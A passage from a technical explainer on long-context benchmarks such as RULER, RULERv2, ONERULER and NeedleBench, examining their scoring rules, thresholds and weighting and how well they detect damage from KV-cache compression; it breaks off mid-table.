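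times, where $\zeta(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the counts add up to $N$. The standard setting is $\alpha = 2$, for which $\zeta(2) \approx 1.645$. The five most frequent words then take up 60.8%, 15.2%, 6.8%, 3.8% and 2.4% of the text. The program replaces the top word with dots, which the prompt tells the model to ignore, so the answers are the words ranked second to fourth. The hard part is telling 3.8% from 2.4%. A smaller $\alpha$ narrows that gap and makes the task harder.

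For the two question-answering tasks, Hsieh and colleagues hide the relevant paragraphs among others drawn at random from the same dataset. Random paragraphs are probably easier to rule out than LongBench's distracting passages, which came paired with the question. These are the only two of RULER's 13 tasks in which remembering facts from training can help a model.

### How RULER scores an answer

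Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths: 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. This gives 39,000 prompts per model. With the same tokenizer, length and random seed, the program should produce the same examples, so a compressed model and its full-cache reference can answer the same questions.

Each prompt ends with the opening words of the answer, such as "The special magic number for harbour mentioned in the provided text is", and the model continues from there. This answer prefix stops the model from refusing or explaining, which had lowered Claude 2.1's score on Kamradt's needle test. It works only if the tester can write the start of the model's reply. According to NVIDIA's *Long-context* documentation, this requires a text-completion interface and may not be possible with chat or reasoning models, for which there is a separate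 setting without the prefix. Scores with and without the prefix are not directly comparable.

RULER's score is the share of target strings that appear in the reply (recall). A model that returns three of the four numbers in a multi-value task scores 75%. Extra words don't lower the score, so the reply "According to page 266, Maria Keller runs it", which scored 40% under LongBench's F1, would score 100% here. Wrong extra answers don't lower it either.

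That matters most for variable tracking. Suppose a compression method deletes the line X3 = X2. A model that follows the chain finds only X1 and X2 and scores 40%. But the standard setting contains only one chain, so every variable planted in the filler belongs to the answer, and a model can list all the variables it sees. It can still read X3 in the line X4 = X3 and name all five variables, and the answer prefix states that there are five.

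A model can score high on standard variable tracking without any multi-hop reasoning. RULER lets testers add more chains, whose variables act as distractors. Testers who do this should also count wrong names, because recall alone would give full credit to a model that listed the variables from every chain.

### Effective length and the weighted averages

Hsieh and colleagues summarize a model's results as its effective length, the longest tested input at which it averages above 85.6% over the 13 tasks. The threshold is Llama2-7B's average at 4,000 tokens, the length of its context window.

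| Model (2024 results) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | Above 128K |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
| Qwen2 72B | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 32K |

GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2.3 points below GPT-4, but it missed the threshold by 0.9 points, so its effective length was 32,000. Qwen2 72B had the same effective length as Llama 3.1 8B but scored 23 points lower at 128,000 tokens.

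The 85.6 threshold for effective length is unreliable. Hsieh and colleagues also list Llama2-7B's scores by category, and these average 87.2 over the 13 tasks. With 87.2 as the threshold, GPT-4, GLM4 and Phi3-medium would each have half their published effective length. The online results table that Hsieh and colleagues maintain, which includes later models, gives Qwen3-14B an effective length above 128,000 tokens, although its score at 128,000 is 85.1, below both thresholds. The scores at each length are a safer basis for comparison.

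Hsieh and colleagues also combine the six scores into two weighted averages. One represents users who mostly have long inputs, with weights that rise from 1 at 4,000 tokens to 6 at 128,000. For GPT-4:

$$\frac{1(96.6) + 2(96.3) + 3(95.2) + 4(93.2) + 5(87.0) + 6(81.2)}{21} = \frac{1869.8}{21} \approx 89.0$$

The other represents users who mostly have short inputs, and reverses the weights:

$$\frac{6(96.6) + 5(96.3) + 4(95.2) + 3(93.2) + 2(87.0) + 1(81.2)}{21} = \frac{1976.7}{21} \approx 94.1$$

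GPT-4's unweighted average is 91.6. It ranked second of the 17 models under both weighting schemes, but the choice of weights changed other models' ranks considerably. Qwen2 72B ranked fourth with the weights that favour short inputs and ninth with those that favour long ones. Ideally, Hsieh and colleagues would have based the weights on the lengths people actually use. Readers who know the lengths in their own work can weight the six scores that way themselves.

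### Eight of the 13 tasks are needle tasks

RULER's average weights its 13 tasks equally. Eight are needle tasks (three single-needle, three multi-key, one multi-value and one multi-query), so they make up 62% of the average. Variable tracking is one task, so a model that failed it completely would lose only $100/13 \approx 7.7$ points. With perfect scores on the other 12 tasks, it would average 92.3, well above the threshold.

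In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B, to split a long document among copies of itself, each with a window of 8,000 tokens. On documents of 320,000 tokens, it got perfect scores on all eight needle tasks, but scored 64% on variable tracking and 18% on common words. Its average was 85.8, just above Hsieh and colleagues' threshold. Sandlund attributes the low score on common words to a lossy method of combining the copies' partial counts. It still scored 93% on frequent words, where the proportions do not change with length.

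The 2024 results show similar gaps between categories. These are scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Category | Tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 99.6 | 84.8 | 92.6 |
| Variable tracking | 1 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 70.4 |
| Aggregation | 2 | 90.9 | 79.7 | 36.2 |
| Question answering | 2 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| All 13 | 13 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 77.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 on the needle tasks but scored less than half as high on aggregation. Its aggregation score fell 61 points from 97.0 at 4,000 tokens, which lowered its average by only 9 points. On the plain needle test, it scored 99.6 at 128,000 tokens.

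### What went wrong in 2024

All 17 models in the original evaluation had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Ten were above the threshold at that length, which Hsieh and colleagues describe as half. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above it at every length they tested. The weakest models had effective lengths below 4,000 tokens. One of these was LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token window. The newest of the 17 models are more than two years old, so the figures are now useful mainly as a record of how the tasks behave.

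The errors are still useful to study, because compression can cause similar ones. Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi-34B, an open-weight model with a 200,000-token context window, on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and on harder versions of the tasks.

The model's score fell steadily as distractors were added. At 256,000 tokens, it was about 40 points lower when the whole input consisted of lookalike needles. The model often returned a number from near the right place, so it had roughly located the needle but could not distinguish it from nearby distractors. It also found codes harder than numbers, and on inputs above 128,000 tokens it sometimes left out part of a 32-digit code.

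Yi-34B returned incomplete lists. Its score fell by about 15 points when the number of queries rose from one to eight, and when one word had several numbers, it often repeated one number instead of finding the others. In variable tracking, it returned nothing or named variables from another chain.

The variable-tracking and common-words prompts begin with one worked example. On the common-words task, Yi-34B didn't copy from the example when inputs were short, but at 128,000 tokens over 80% of its output was copied from it. When the example was removed, the model copied the beginning of the input instead.

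It also guessed from memory. As the number of distracting paragraphs grew, its question-answering score fell towards its score with no documents, and some of its wrong answers were the same ones it gave without them. Mistral 7B did something similar on the common-words task, returning words like "the" and "a" that are common in English but that it had not counted in the list.

Yi-34B made all these errors with its full cache. If a compressed model repeats numbers or copies the worked example, a tester has to check whether the full-cache model does the same before blaming compression.

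### What Hsieh and colleagues say RULER cannot show

RULER reports one score per length, with no breakdown by where the evidence was in the text. An eviction rule that keeps only the newest tokens would lose most of the needles planted early, and the score would fall without showing that the losses were concentrated there. Kamradt's grid shows results by depth, and Hsieh and colleagues planned to add position control to their program.

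RULER's tasks also have no demonstrated link to realistic work. Word counting stands in for summarization, and variable tracking for following a person or thing through a text, but Hsieh and colleagues could not check either substitution because they had no realistic tasks that were easy enough to grade. They recommend RULER as a convenient check on behaviour and say it should not replace more realistic tests. The NeedleBench paper criticizes tasks like these more sharply, arguing that so much irrelevant filler makes them easy.

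Hsieh and colleagues did only preliminary tests of how much prompt wording affects scores, and they barely varied details such as variable name length. A difference of a few points between two versions of the prompt would not be surprising. They also warn that high scores at 4,000 tokens do not show perfect ability on short inputs, because they chose tasks that are easy at that length.

### RULERv2: from finding to solving

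When a model answers a question about a long input incorrectly, it may have missed the evidence, or found it and reasoned badly. *RULERv2*, the 2025 successor, tries to separate these failures by raising the difficulty in steps, from plain retrieval to solving a problem with the retrieved evidence.

*Add RULERv2* (hsiehjackson, 2025), the code contribution that brought the benchmark into NVIDIA's evaluation software, describes 12 tasks. They cover three domains (multi-key needles, multi-value needles and questions on several documents) at four levels called basic, easy, medium and hard. The basic needle tasks fill the input with similar sentences that assign ten-digit numbers to words. The higher levels of the multi-key domain replace these sentences with exam questions from datasets such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the tasks range from retrieving a question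 to solving it. The document questions come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

This helps diagnose a compressed model. If the model still retrieves the right mathematics problem from the input but no longer solves it correctly, compression has preserved retrieval but damaged the model's ability to use what it retrieves. If it retrieves the wrong problem, the failure is in retrieval, and its solution is little evidence of its mathematical ability.

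The overall score is the plain mean of the 12 tasks, so each domain counts for a third. The grader gives full credit if the correct string appears in the reply and partial credit for a near match, depending on how many words would have to change. A model that answers "Maria Lopez" instead of "Maria Keller" can earn half the credit for naming the wrong person. A ten-digit number counts as a single word, so a reply with one wrong digit earns nothing. RULERv2 has no variable tracking or word counting, so testing aggregation still requires the original RULER.

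*RULERv2* tested 7 closed and 24 open-weight models. All of them got worse as the input grew, including those with context windows of a million tokens. Models did better when the prompt told them to retrieve first and then solve than when it asked for both in one step, and models that wrote out their reasoning used this two-step approach without being told to. Even the best open-weight models had trouble with basic retrieval and copying, which led to errors on the harder levels.

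NVIDIA publishes example scores for several models from 2025:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 94.3 | 91.4 | 89.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 91.3 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 92.9 | 85.3 | 75.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 87.3 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 |

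Models have more room to improve on RULERv2 than on the original RULER. At 128,000 tokens, an earlier release of Qwen3-235B scored 90.6 on RULER, while two later releases scored 75.7 and 78.2 on RULERv2. Gemini scored higher with written-out reasoning at every length where NVIDIA lists results with and without it. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.6 points higher than the instruct version at 8,000 tokens but 2.5 points lower at 128,000.

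NVIDIA also gives an average for each model, but it covers only lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B averages 83.7, although its score falls to 36.1 at a million tokens.

### ONERULER: other languages, and the option of "none"

RULER is in English. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adapts seven RULER tasks to 26 languages, with native speakers translating the instructions. Five of the seven are needle tasks and two are common-words tasks. Each has 50 examples per language at 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

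Polish ranked first at the two longer lengths, and English ranked sixth. The gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages grew with length. On the single-needle task, the five languages with the largest Wikipedias led the five with the smallest by 11 points at 8,000 tokens and by 34 points at 128,000. A test in English can therefore miss most of the difficulty a model has with long inputs in Swahili or Tamil.

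The number of tokens in a text also depends on its language and the model's tokenizer. One of the Tamil documents came to 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokenizer and 103,990 with Qwen's. Kim and colleagues mainly compare models at equal token counts, so some models read much more text than others. They also compared the models on identical text, and their conclusions about the ranking did not change significantly.

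ONERULER's needle tasks also tell the model to answer "none" if the text doesn't contain the requested number. This instruction sharply lowered scores on the single-needle task, even though the number is always there. Many of the errors came from models wrongly answering "none", which OpenAI's o3-mini-high did especially often. As with Claude 2.1, the score depends partly on the model's willingness to answer. RULER's answer prefix hides this by starting the answer for the model. A compressed model that has become slightly less sure of what it read could therefore look unharmed on RULER and much worse on ONERULER.

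Kim and colleagues count a multi-query answer as correct only if it contains the number for every query. RULER gives partial credit, so the same answers would score higher whenever a model found some but not all of the numbers.

One of the two common-words tasks keeps RULER's frequencies, with each answer word appearing 30 times and every other word three times. The harder task uses 20 and 10, and no model scored above 1% on it. Like a saturated task, it is useless for judging compression, because the reference model's score is already too low to fall much further.

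### Recent scores

The strongest models now do about as well on RULER at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000. Sandlund measured GPT-5.4 at 95.4 at both lengths and no lower than 92.9 at the four lengths tested in between, and calls the benchmark largely saturated for frontier models. Qwen3.6-35B, before the extra training, scored 92.3, 93.8 and 93.8 at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, the last being the longest input Sandlund could give it whole. RULER hardly separates the two models, but on OOLONG-synth, an aggregation benchmark from 2025, GPT-5.4 scored 60.0 at 40,000 tokens and Qwen3.6-35B scored 38.8.

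Sandlund used five questions per task, or 65 at each length, so one question changes the score by about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of GPT-5.4's six scores differ by fewer than two questions. Hsieh and colleagues used 6,500 questions at each length, 100 times as many, and a comparison needs a number closer to theirs to detect a loss of one or two points.

RULER's two-hop questions probably leave the most room for improvement. *Merlin* (2026), which tests a method for removing duplicate text from prompts, ran three of the 13 tasks on commercial models with 50 questions each. On the unshortened prompts, Gemini answered every multi-key question correctly at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with codes as both keys and values. On the two-hop questions, Claude scored 76% at 8,000 tokens and 74% at 16,000, and GPT-5.1 scored 76% at 8,000.

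Claude's two scores differ by one question, so length is unlikely to explain the missing quarter of the marks. Some of those marks may have been lost on correct answers that do not contain the exact reference string. A model that scored 100 on the other 11 tasks and 75 on both question-answering tasks would average 96.2, so an average in the mid-90s leaves little room to improve.

A "RULER score" in a recent report may not cover all 13 tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses only the four kinds of needle task, with 100 examples of each at a million tokens, and labels the result a RULER subset. A needle-only score does not measure whether a model can aggregate information or follow a chain, however long the input is.

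RULER scores are also harder to interpret when a model has trained on the test format. *Q-RAG*, a 2025 paper on teaching a system to retrieve evidence in several steps, compares several models on RULER and reports that Titans, Atlas, Mamba2 and Beam Retriever had all been fine-tuned on RULER itself, and LongRoPE2 on similar needle tasks. The Q-RAG system had also trained on the needle tasks, and its scores on them are near perfect. For the two-hop questions, it trained on HotpotQA, the dataset they come from. A model trained on thousands of sentences about magic numbers may have learned to look for that sentence, so its score is a much weaker guide to how it will read a case file.

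## NeedleBench: separate facts and family chains

RULER reaches its longer lengths mostly by adding filler, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize in *NeedleBench*. A few relevant sentences are easy to pick out of a mass of unrelated text, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read a text in which most sentences matter. The paper calls mostly irrelevant input information-sparse and input in which nearly every sentence matters information-dense. Its benchmark has three sparse tasks and one dense task, the Ancestral Trace Challenge.

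The first version of the benchmark came out in 2024 with a title about retrieval and reasoning in a window of a million tokens. The 2025 title refers to "varying information densities", and the newer results include reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. OpenCompass' *Needle In A Haystack Evaluation*, the documentation for the open-source platform that runs the benchmark, notes that the second version also changed how the datasets are built and some details of the tasks. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Everything below concerns the 2025 version.

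### Three tasks with filler

The sparse tasks come in English and Chinese, with ready-made settings from 4,000 to a million tokens:

- **One needle.** The program hides one fact in a long text and asks for it, as in Kamradt's test.
- **Several needles.** The program hides several unrelated facts at different places, and the model must report them all. This is branched evidence, and compression researchers have used the task on compressed caches.
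- **Reasoning.** The program hides two to five facts about family relations, and the model must connect them. One sentence might give Hugo as Nina's father and another, far away, Tomas as Hugo's father. To name Nina's earliest known ancestor, the model needs both.

Because the people are made up, a model cannot answer the family questions from memory, as it often can with HotpotQA.

The published scoring formula for a reply is short. If $W$ is the set of keywords that count as answers, then

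$$s = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if the reply contains any keyword in } W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This works when there is one needle. With several, the word "any" becomes a problem if a grader applies the formula literally to the whole set. Suppose the program hides five facts. Three plausible grading rules give very different scores:

| Facts in the reply | Any keyword is enough | Equal credit for each fact | All five required |
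|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 of 5 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Under the any-keyword rule, a compressed model could lose four out of five facts on every question and still get a perfect score. A tester checking for complete retrieval should read the grading function in the installed code, save the replies, and rescore them with every keyword required. The published formula also doesn't penalize extra wrong answers, so the rescoring should count those too.

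### How much a strict grader changes

Strict grading can turn a near-perfect retrieval score into a very low one, even without compression. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, gave models a list of random pairs, each a ten-digit key and a whole number, and asked for every key paired with a given number. A reply counted as correct only if it listed all of those keys and nothing else. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions that each of two 2024 models answered correctly.

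| Keys to find | GPT-4o, 100 pairs | GPT-4o, 1,000 pairs | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 pairs | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 94 |
| 5 | 98 | 45 | 82 | 66 |
| 10 | 85 | 5 | 48 | 18 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 2 |

If Gemini had found each key independently with probability 0.94, it would have found all the keys in lists of five, ten and twenty 73%, 54% and 29% of the time. Its actual scores were 66, 18 and 2, much lower for the longer lists. So a single-needle score, even raised to the power of the number of keys, can badly overestimate how often a model finds them all.

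An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests why. They trained simple classifiers to predict the next keys from a model's internal state just before it wrote each one. On questions with three matching keys, the classifiers could predict the first key from the state just before the model wrote it, but could not predict the second or third from that same state. The model apparently looked up the keys one at a time, and each later look-up was less reliable than the one before.

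Written-out reasoning helped, but only when it was long enough. In another version of the test, GPT-4o read 100 invented student résumés and had to list all ten students from one university. It scored 0 when it answered directly and 10 when the prompt told it to think step by step without checking each item. Checking every résumé in turn raised the score to 20, and also rewriting the list of matches each time it grew raised it to 90. If there are $N$ items and $n$ matches, this last method takes

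$$N + (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = N + \frac{n^2+n}{2}$$

steps, or 155 for the résumés. Across the tests with 100 items, replies averaged about 1,700 tokens with this method and 12 with direct answers. A several-needle score therefore depends heavily on how much the tester lets the model write, and a comparison between a compressed model and its full-cache reference should give both the same allowance.

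### Two easy tasks hold up the average

NeedleBench's overall score for the sparse tasks is the plain mean of the three. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, scored 100 on one needle, 99.3 on several needles and 45.9 on reasoning:

$$\frac{100 + 99.3 + 45.9}{3} \approx 81.7$$

The published figure is 81.8, and rounding in the three scores accounts for the difference. The model therefore scored in the eighties overall even though it got fewer than half of the reasoning questions right.

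The mean can also hide a loss in reasoning. A model with perfect retrieval and no correct reasoning answers would still score 66.7. If compression halved Qwen's reasoning score without affecting retrieval, its overall score would drop only from 81.8 to about 74.

Li and colleagues found the same gap at 128,000 tokens, where most models scored close to 100 on the retrieval tasks but every model scored below 50 on reasoning.

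Even a score in the forties may overstate how well a model connects facts. Consider a model that finds all the family facts and then names one of the ancestors at random. With two facts there are two ancestors to choose from, so it is right half the time, and with five facts it is right a fifth of the time. If the questions are spread evenly over two, three, four and five facts, it scores

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \frac15\right) \approx 32\%$$

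Some of Qwen's score of 45.9 could therefore come from good retrieval and lucky guesses. Separate scores for two-fact and five-fact questions are more informative than the average.

### The Ancestral Trace Challenge

The Ancestral Trace Challenge removes the filler. The whole text consists of statements about family relations, in shuffled order, and the model has to link them. The number of facts doubles from 2 up to 512, which gives nine levels. Here is a small example with five facts:

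1. Ruth is Tomas's mother.
2. Ivan is Clara's father.
3. Clara is Ruth's mother.
4. Hugo is Nina's father.
5. Tomas is Hugo's father.

The task is to find Nina's earliest ancestor in the text. Only sentence 4 mentions Nina, and it leads to Hugo. Sentence 5 leads from Hugo to Tomas, sentence 1 from Tomas to Ruth, sentence 3 from Ruth to Clara, and sentence 2 from Clara to Ivan. No sentence names a parent of Ivan, so Ivan is the answer. This is a multi-hop chain because finding the answer requires linking all five sentences.

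Questions about the earliest ancestor have a shortcut, though. In an unbroken chain, every name appears twice except the two at the ends. Nina is in the question, so the answer must be the other name that appears once. A model could find Ivan by counting names, without following the chain. Asking for Nina's great-grandparent, or for the number of generations between two people, would prevent this.

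Suppose compression destroys sentence 1. Someone following the chain from Nina would reach Tomas, find no parent for him, and confidently give him as the answer, although the correct ancestor is three generations further back.

### From nine accuracies to one score

The overall score for the chains weights each level by its number of facts. If $A_n$ is the accuracy on chains of $n$ facts, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum n A_n}{\sum n}, \qquad n = 2, 4, 8, \dots, 512$$

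The nine fact counts add up to 1,022, so the 512-fact level has about half of the total weight and the 256-fact level about a quarter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 44.0.

Li and colleagues also report ENL-50, the longest chain that a model solves at least half the time. It is 256 facts for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for GPT-4.1.

A simple calculation relates the two measures. If a model follows each link correctly with the same probability and solves exactly half of its 256-fact chains, that probability must be $0.5^{1/256}$, or 99.73%, about one mistake in 370 links. The accuracies in this table are calculated from these assumptions and are not DeepSeek-R1's measured results.

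| Facts in the chain | Weight | Accuracy at 99.73% per link | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 95.8% | 1.5 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 91.7% | 2.9 |
| 64 | 6.3% | 84.1% | 5.3 |
| 128 | 12.5% | 70.7% | 8.9 |
| 256 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 12.5 |
| 512 | 50.1% | 25.0% | 12.5 |

The points add up to about 45, close to DeepSeek-R1's 44.0, although the plain average of the nine accuracies is 79. A low, steady error rate would therefore produce about the published score. But the score doesn't prove that the errors were steady, because a model that solved every chain up to 128 facts, 76% of those with 256 and none with 512 would also score about 44.

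The same calculation for an ENL-50 of 64 gives a per-link accuracy of 98.9% and a score of about 13. Raising per-link accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 98.9% to 99.73%, quadruples the ENL-50. This sensitivity helps detect compression damage, because a slight increase in errors that a needle test would miss accumulates over hundreds of steps.

The weighting makes losses in small models hard to see. By the same calculation, a model with an ENL-50 of 8 would score about 1.4 overall, and if compression halved its ENL-50 to 4, the score would fall to about 0.6. That drop looks like noise, even though the model can now follow chains only half as long. Accuracy at the lengths where the uncompressed model succeeds fairly often shows the damage much better.

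ENL-50 shares a weakness with RULER's effective length: it depends on a threshold. If accuracy on 256-fact chains slips from 52% to 48%, ENL-50 halves, but if it drops from 95% to 51%, ENL-50 stays the same. Because the number of facts doubles at each level, a model that can handle up to 300 or 400 facts at least half the time still gets an ENL-50 of 256.

### Stopping too early

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which do well on mathematics benchmarks, had trouble retrieving information and reasoning continuously through these texts, even fairly short ones. They call one common failure "under-thinking", in which the model stops reasoning too soon although the information it needs is still in the text.

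In the five-fact example, an under-thinking model would go from Nina to Hugo to Tomas, conclude that the text contains nothing about Tomas's parents, and stop there with the answer "Tomas", even though sentence 1 names his mother.

That is also the answer the compressed model gave after losing sentence 1, so a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the evidence was missing or the model stopped early. Running the same chain with the full cache helps separate these cases. If the full-cache model also stops at Tomas, compression probably didn't cause the failure. If it reaches Ivan, compression has either destroyed the link or made the model more likely to stop before finding it. Asking the compressed model directly who Tomas's mother is would then show whether it can still retrieve the link. If the eviction rule scores tokens against the question, the tester has to ask this using the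 cache compressed for the original question.

### Dense inputs are still short

In the Ancestral Trace Challenge, a chain of 512 facts fills only about 9,600 tokens, or 7.5% of a 128,000-token window. The challenge therefore tests how well a model handles densely packed facts much more than how well it handles long text. A longer text also always means a longer chain, so either the added length or the added difficulty could cause a drop in score.

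None of NeedleBench's four tasks is both very long and dense. The three sparse tasks can be any length, but the reasoning task never has more than five facts. At 19 tokens each, five facts make up less than 0.1% of a 128,000-token input. Many real documents fall between sparse and dense. In the warehouse file, most pages are irrelevant to any one question, but a question about the sequence of events might need fifty of them.

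Filler clearly hasn't kept the retrieval tasks hard, but it seems to make a test harder when a model must also connect the facts it finds. No model scored above 50 at 128,000 tokens on a question with two to five family facts, while DeepSeek-R1 solved at least half of its 256-fact chains with no filler. The comparison is rough, because it sets the best result on one task against a range of models on another. It still suggests that finding and connecting a few facts in a long text is difficult in a different way from following many facts in a short one, and that a tester needs both kinds of task.

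Density also depends on the question. Yu and colleagues gave models the same kind of list of keys and numbers, but asked for the key whose number fell within a certain range. No wording in the list matches such a question, so the model has to check every number, which makes the list dense. GPT-4o answered 97% correctly with 4 pairs, 87% with 10, 38% with 100 and 5% with 1,000. The list is sparse when the question gives the exact number, and GPT-4o had answered 60% of those questions correctly with 1,000 pairs.

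The dense chains are especially hard for eviction. With a 10% budget, a 512-fact text keeps about 960 tokens, enough for roughly 51 facts. No eviction rule can keep a chain that needs all 512, so scores near zero would be expected and would not show which rule is better. Quantization could pass because it keeps an entry for every token. Chains are therefore useful for comparing quantization settings, or eviction rules with very generous budgets.

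The closed models in the published results date from 2025 or earlier, so their results on chains of 64 or 256 facts don't set a limit for current models. Anyone using the challenge today should first measure the uncompressed reference model's accuracy at increasing chain lengths, then test the compressed copy at lengths the reference solves often but not always.

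## Choosing a test that can still show a difference

LongBench, RULER and NeedleBench all measure how well a model uses a long input, but they differ in what the model must do and how much the tester controls.

| | LongBench (2023) | RULER | NeedleBench (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | One fact, facts from several documents, summaries, some counting | One fact, lookalikes, several facts, a simple chain, word counting | One fact, several facts, connecting two to five facts, chains of up to 512 facts |
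| Length | Fixed by the documents; English inputs average 6,711 words | Any; usually 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | 4,000 to a million tokens with filler; about 9,600 at most for the chains |
| Position of the evidence | Not controlled | Not controlled, and no scores by position | Needles at different depths |
| Help from memorized knowledge | Large on the Wikipedia questions | Possible on two of the 13 tasks | None on the family questions |
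| Scoring | Word overlap, exact match or edit similarity, depending on the task | Share of the target strings in the reply | Any expected keyword; accuracy weighted by length for the chains |
| Items | 4,750 | 500 per task and length in the original evaluation | As many as the tester generates |

RULER covers all five demands from the warehouse file, although a model can pass its standard chain task without following the chain. NeedleBench has the longest chains, and LongBench has the real documents. The choice also depends on how well the models already do, because a test can't show a difference between models that all get the same score on it.

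### What a perfect score leaves open

A model that answers 100 out of 100 needle questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 3%. A model with that error rate would get a perfect score with probability $0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%$, which is close to the usual 5% cutoff for ruling a possibility out. After a perfect score on $n$ questions, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$, or 0.6% for 500 questions.

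Two models of quite different strength can therefore get the same score. In the NeedleBench calculation, a model that followed 98.9% of links correctly could handle chains of 64 facts, and one that followed 99.73% could handle 256. If they answered single-needle questions correctly at these rates, the first would score 100 out of 100 in 33% of runs and the second in 76%, so both would have perfect scores about a quarter of the time.

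Harder questions separate models that rarely miss a fact faster than more questions do. If errors are independent, a model that misses 1% of single facts gets 90% of ten-fact questions completely right, and one that misses 3% gets 74%. A tester with time for only 100 questions therefore learns more from ten-fact questions, graded as correct only if all ten facts are right, than from single-fact questions.

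A test can also be too hard to show a difference. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new compression method, reports that Llama 3.1 8B with its full cache scored 27.2 on RULER's common-words task at 32,000 tokens, 6.1 at 64,000 and 0.3 at 96,000. At 96,000 tokens, compression could destroy the whole word list and lower the score by only 0.3 points.

Some metrics barely differ between models, even when scores are far from the minimum and maximum. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with a grader that breaks the reference summary into single claims and has GPT-4o check which of them the model's summary supports. On one summarization dataset at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o had ROUGE-L scores of 17.3 and 17.0, while the claim-checking grader gave them 15.3 and 32.9.

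### Four ways to make the task harder

A model can pass Kamradt's needle test by matching words, so one way to make the test harder is to remove the words that the needle shares with the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) uses needles that have almost no words in common with the question. For example, one needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 98.1% on inputs of 1,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000.

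This kind of needle should be especially hard for eviction rules like SnapKV's, which keep the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to. Shared words draw attention to the needle, so without them the rule is more likely to delete it before the model can make the connection.

**Adding near-identical needles.** OpenAI's MRCR v2 test fills the input with a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Several requests are the same, for example eight for a poem about lighthouses. The model then has to reproduce one of those poems, say the fifth. The question identifies the poem only by its position, so the model must keep track of the order. The grade depends on how closely the reply matches the original text, so a compressed cache has to preserve the whole poem as well as its place in the sequence.

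**GraphWalks makes the model trace a graph.** The input to this benchmark, also from OpenAI, is a long list of links between randomly named points. In one version, the model must find a point's parents, meaning all the points that link directly to it. This is branched evidence, because the links may be anywhere in the list. In the other version, the model must find all the points a given number of steps from a starting point. This version is called BFS, for breadth-first search, the usual method of solving it by hand, which finds all the points one step away, then all the points one step beyond those.

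The BFS version combines a multi-hop chain with branched evidence. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D and E, and C links to F. The points two steps from A are D, E and F. If compression destroys the link from A to C, the model returns "D, E", for 100% precision, 67% recall and an F1 of 80%. If it destroys the link from A to B, the model returns "F", for an F1 of 50%. Either answer looks complete, and the size of the loss depends on how many of the correct points can be reached only through the missing link.

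**In some tests, every passage counts toward the answer.** Oolong, a 2025 benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues, tests models on questions about the whole of a long input. In its synthetic half, the model reads a long list of short texts, classifies each one, and answers a question about the totals. For the warehouse file, an equivalent question would be how many witnesses seem to blame the owner. RULER's word-counting tasks don't require classification, because the words to count are already in the text. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, each got less than half of Oolong's questions right at 128,000 tokens.

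### Scores of recent models

Some of these harder tests are already close to saturation. The table gives results from 2026, with the stronger model of each pair first.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
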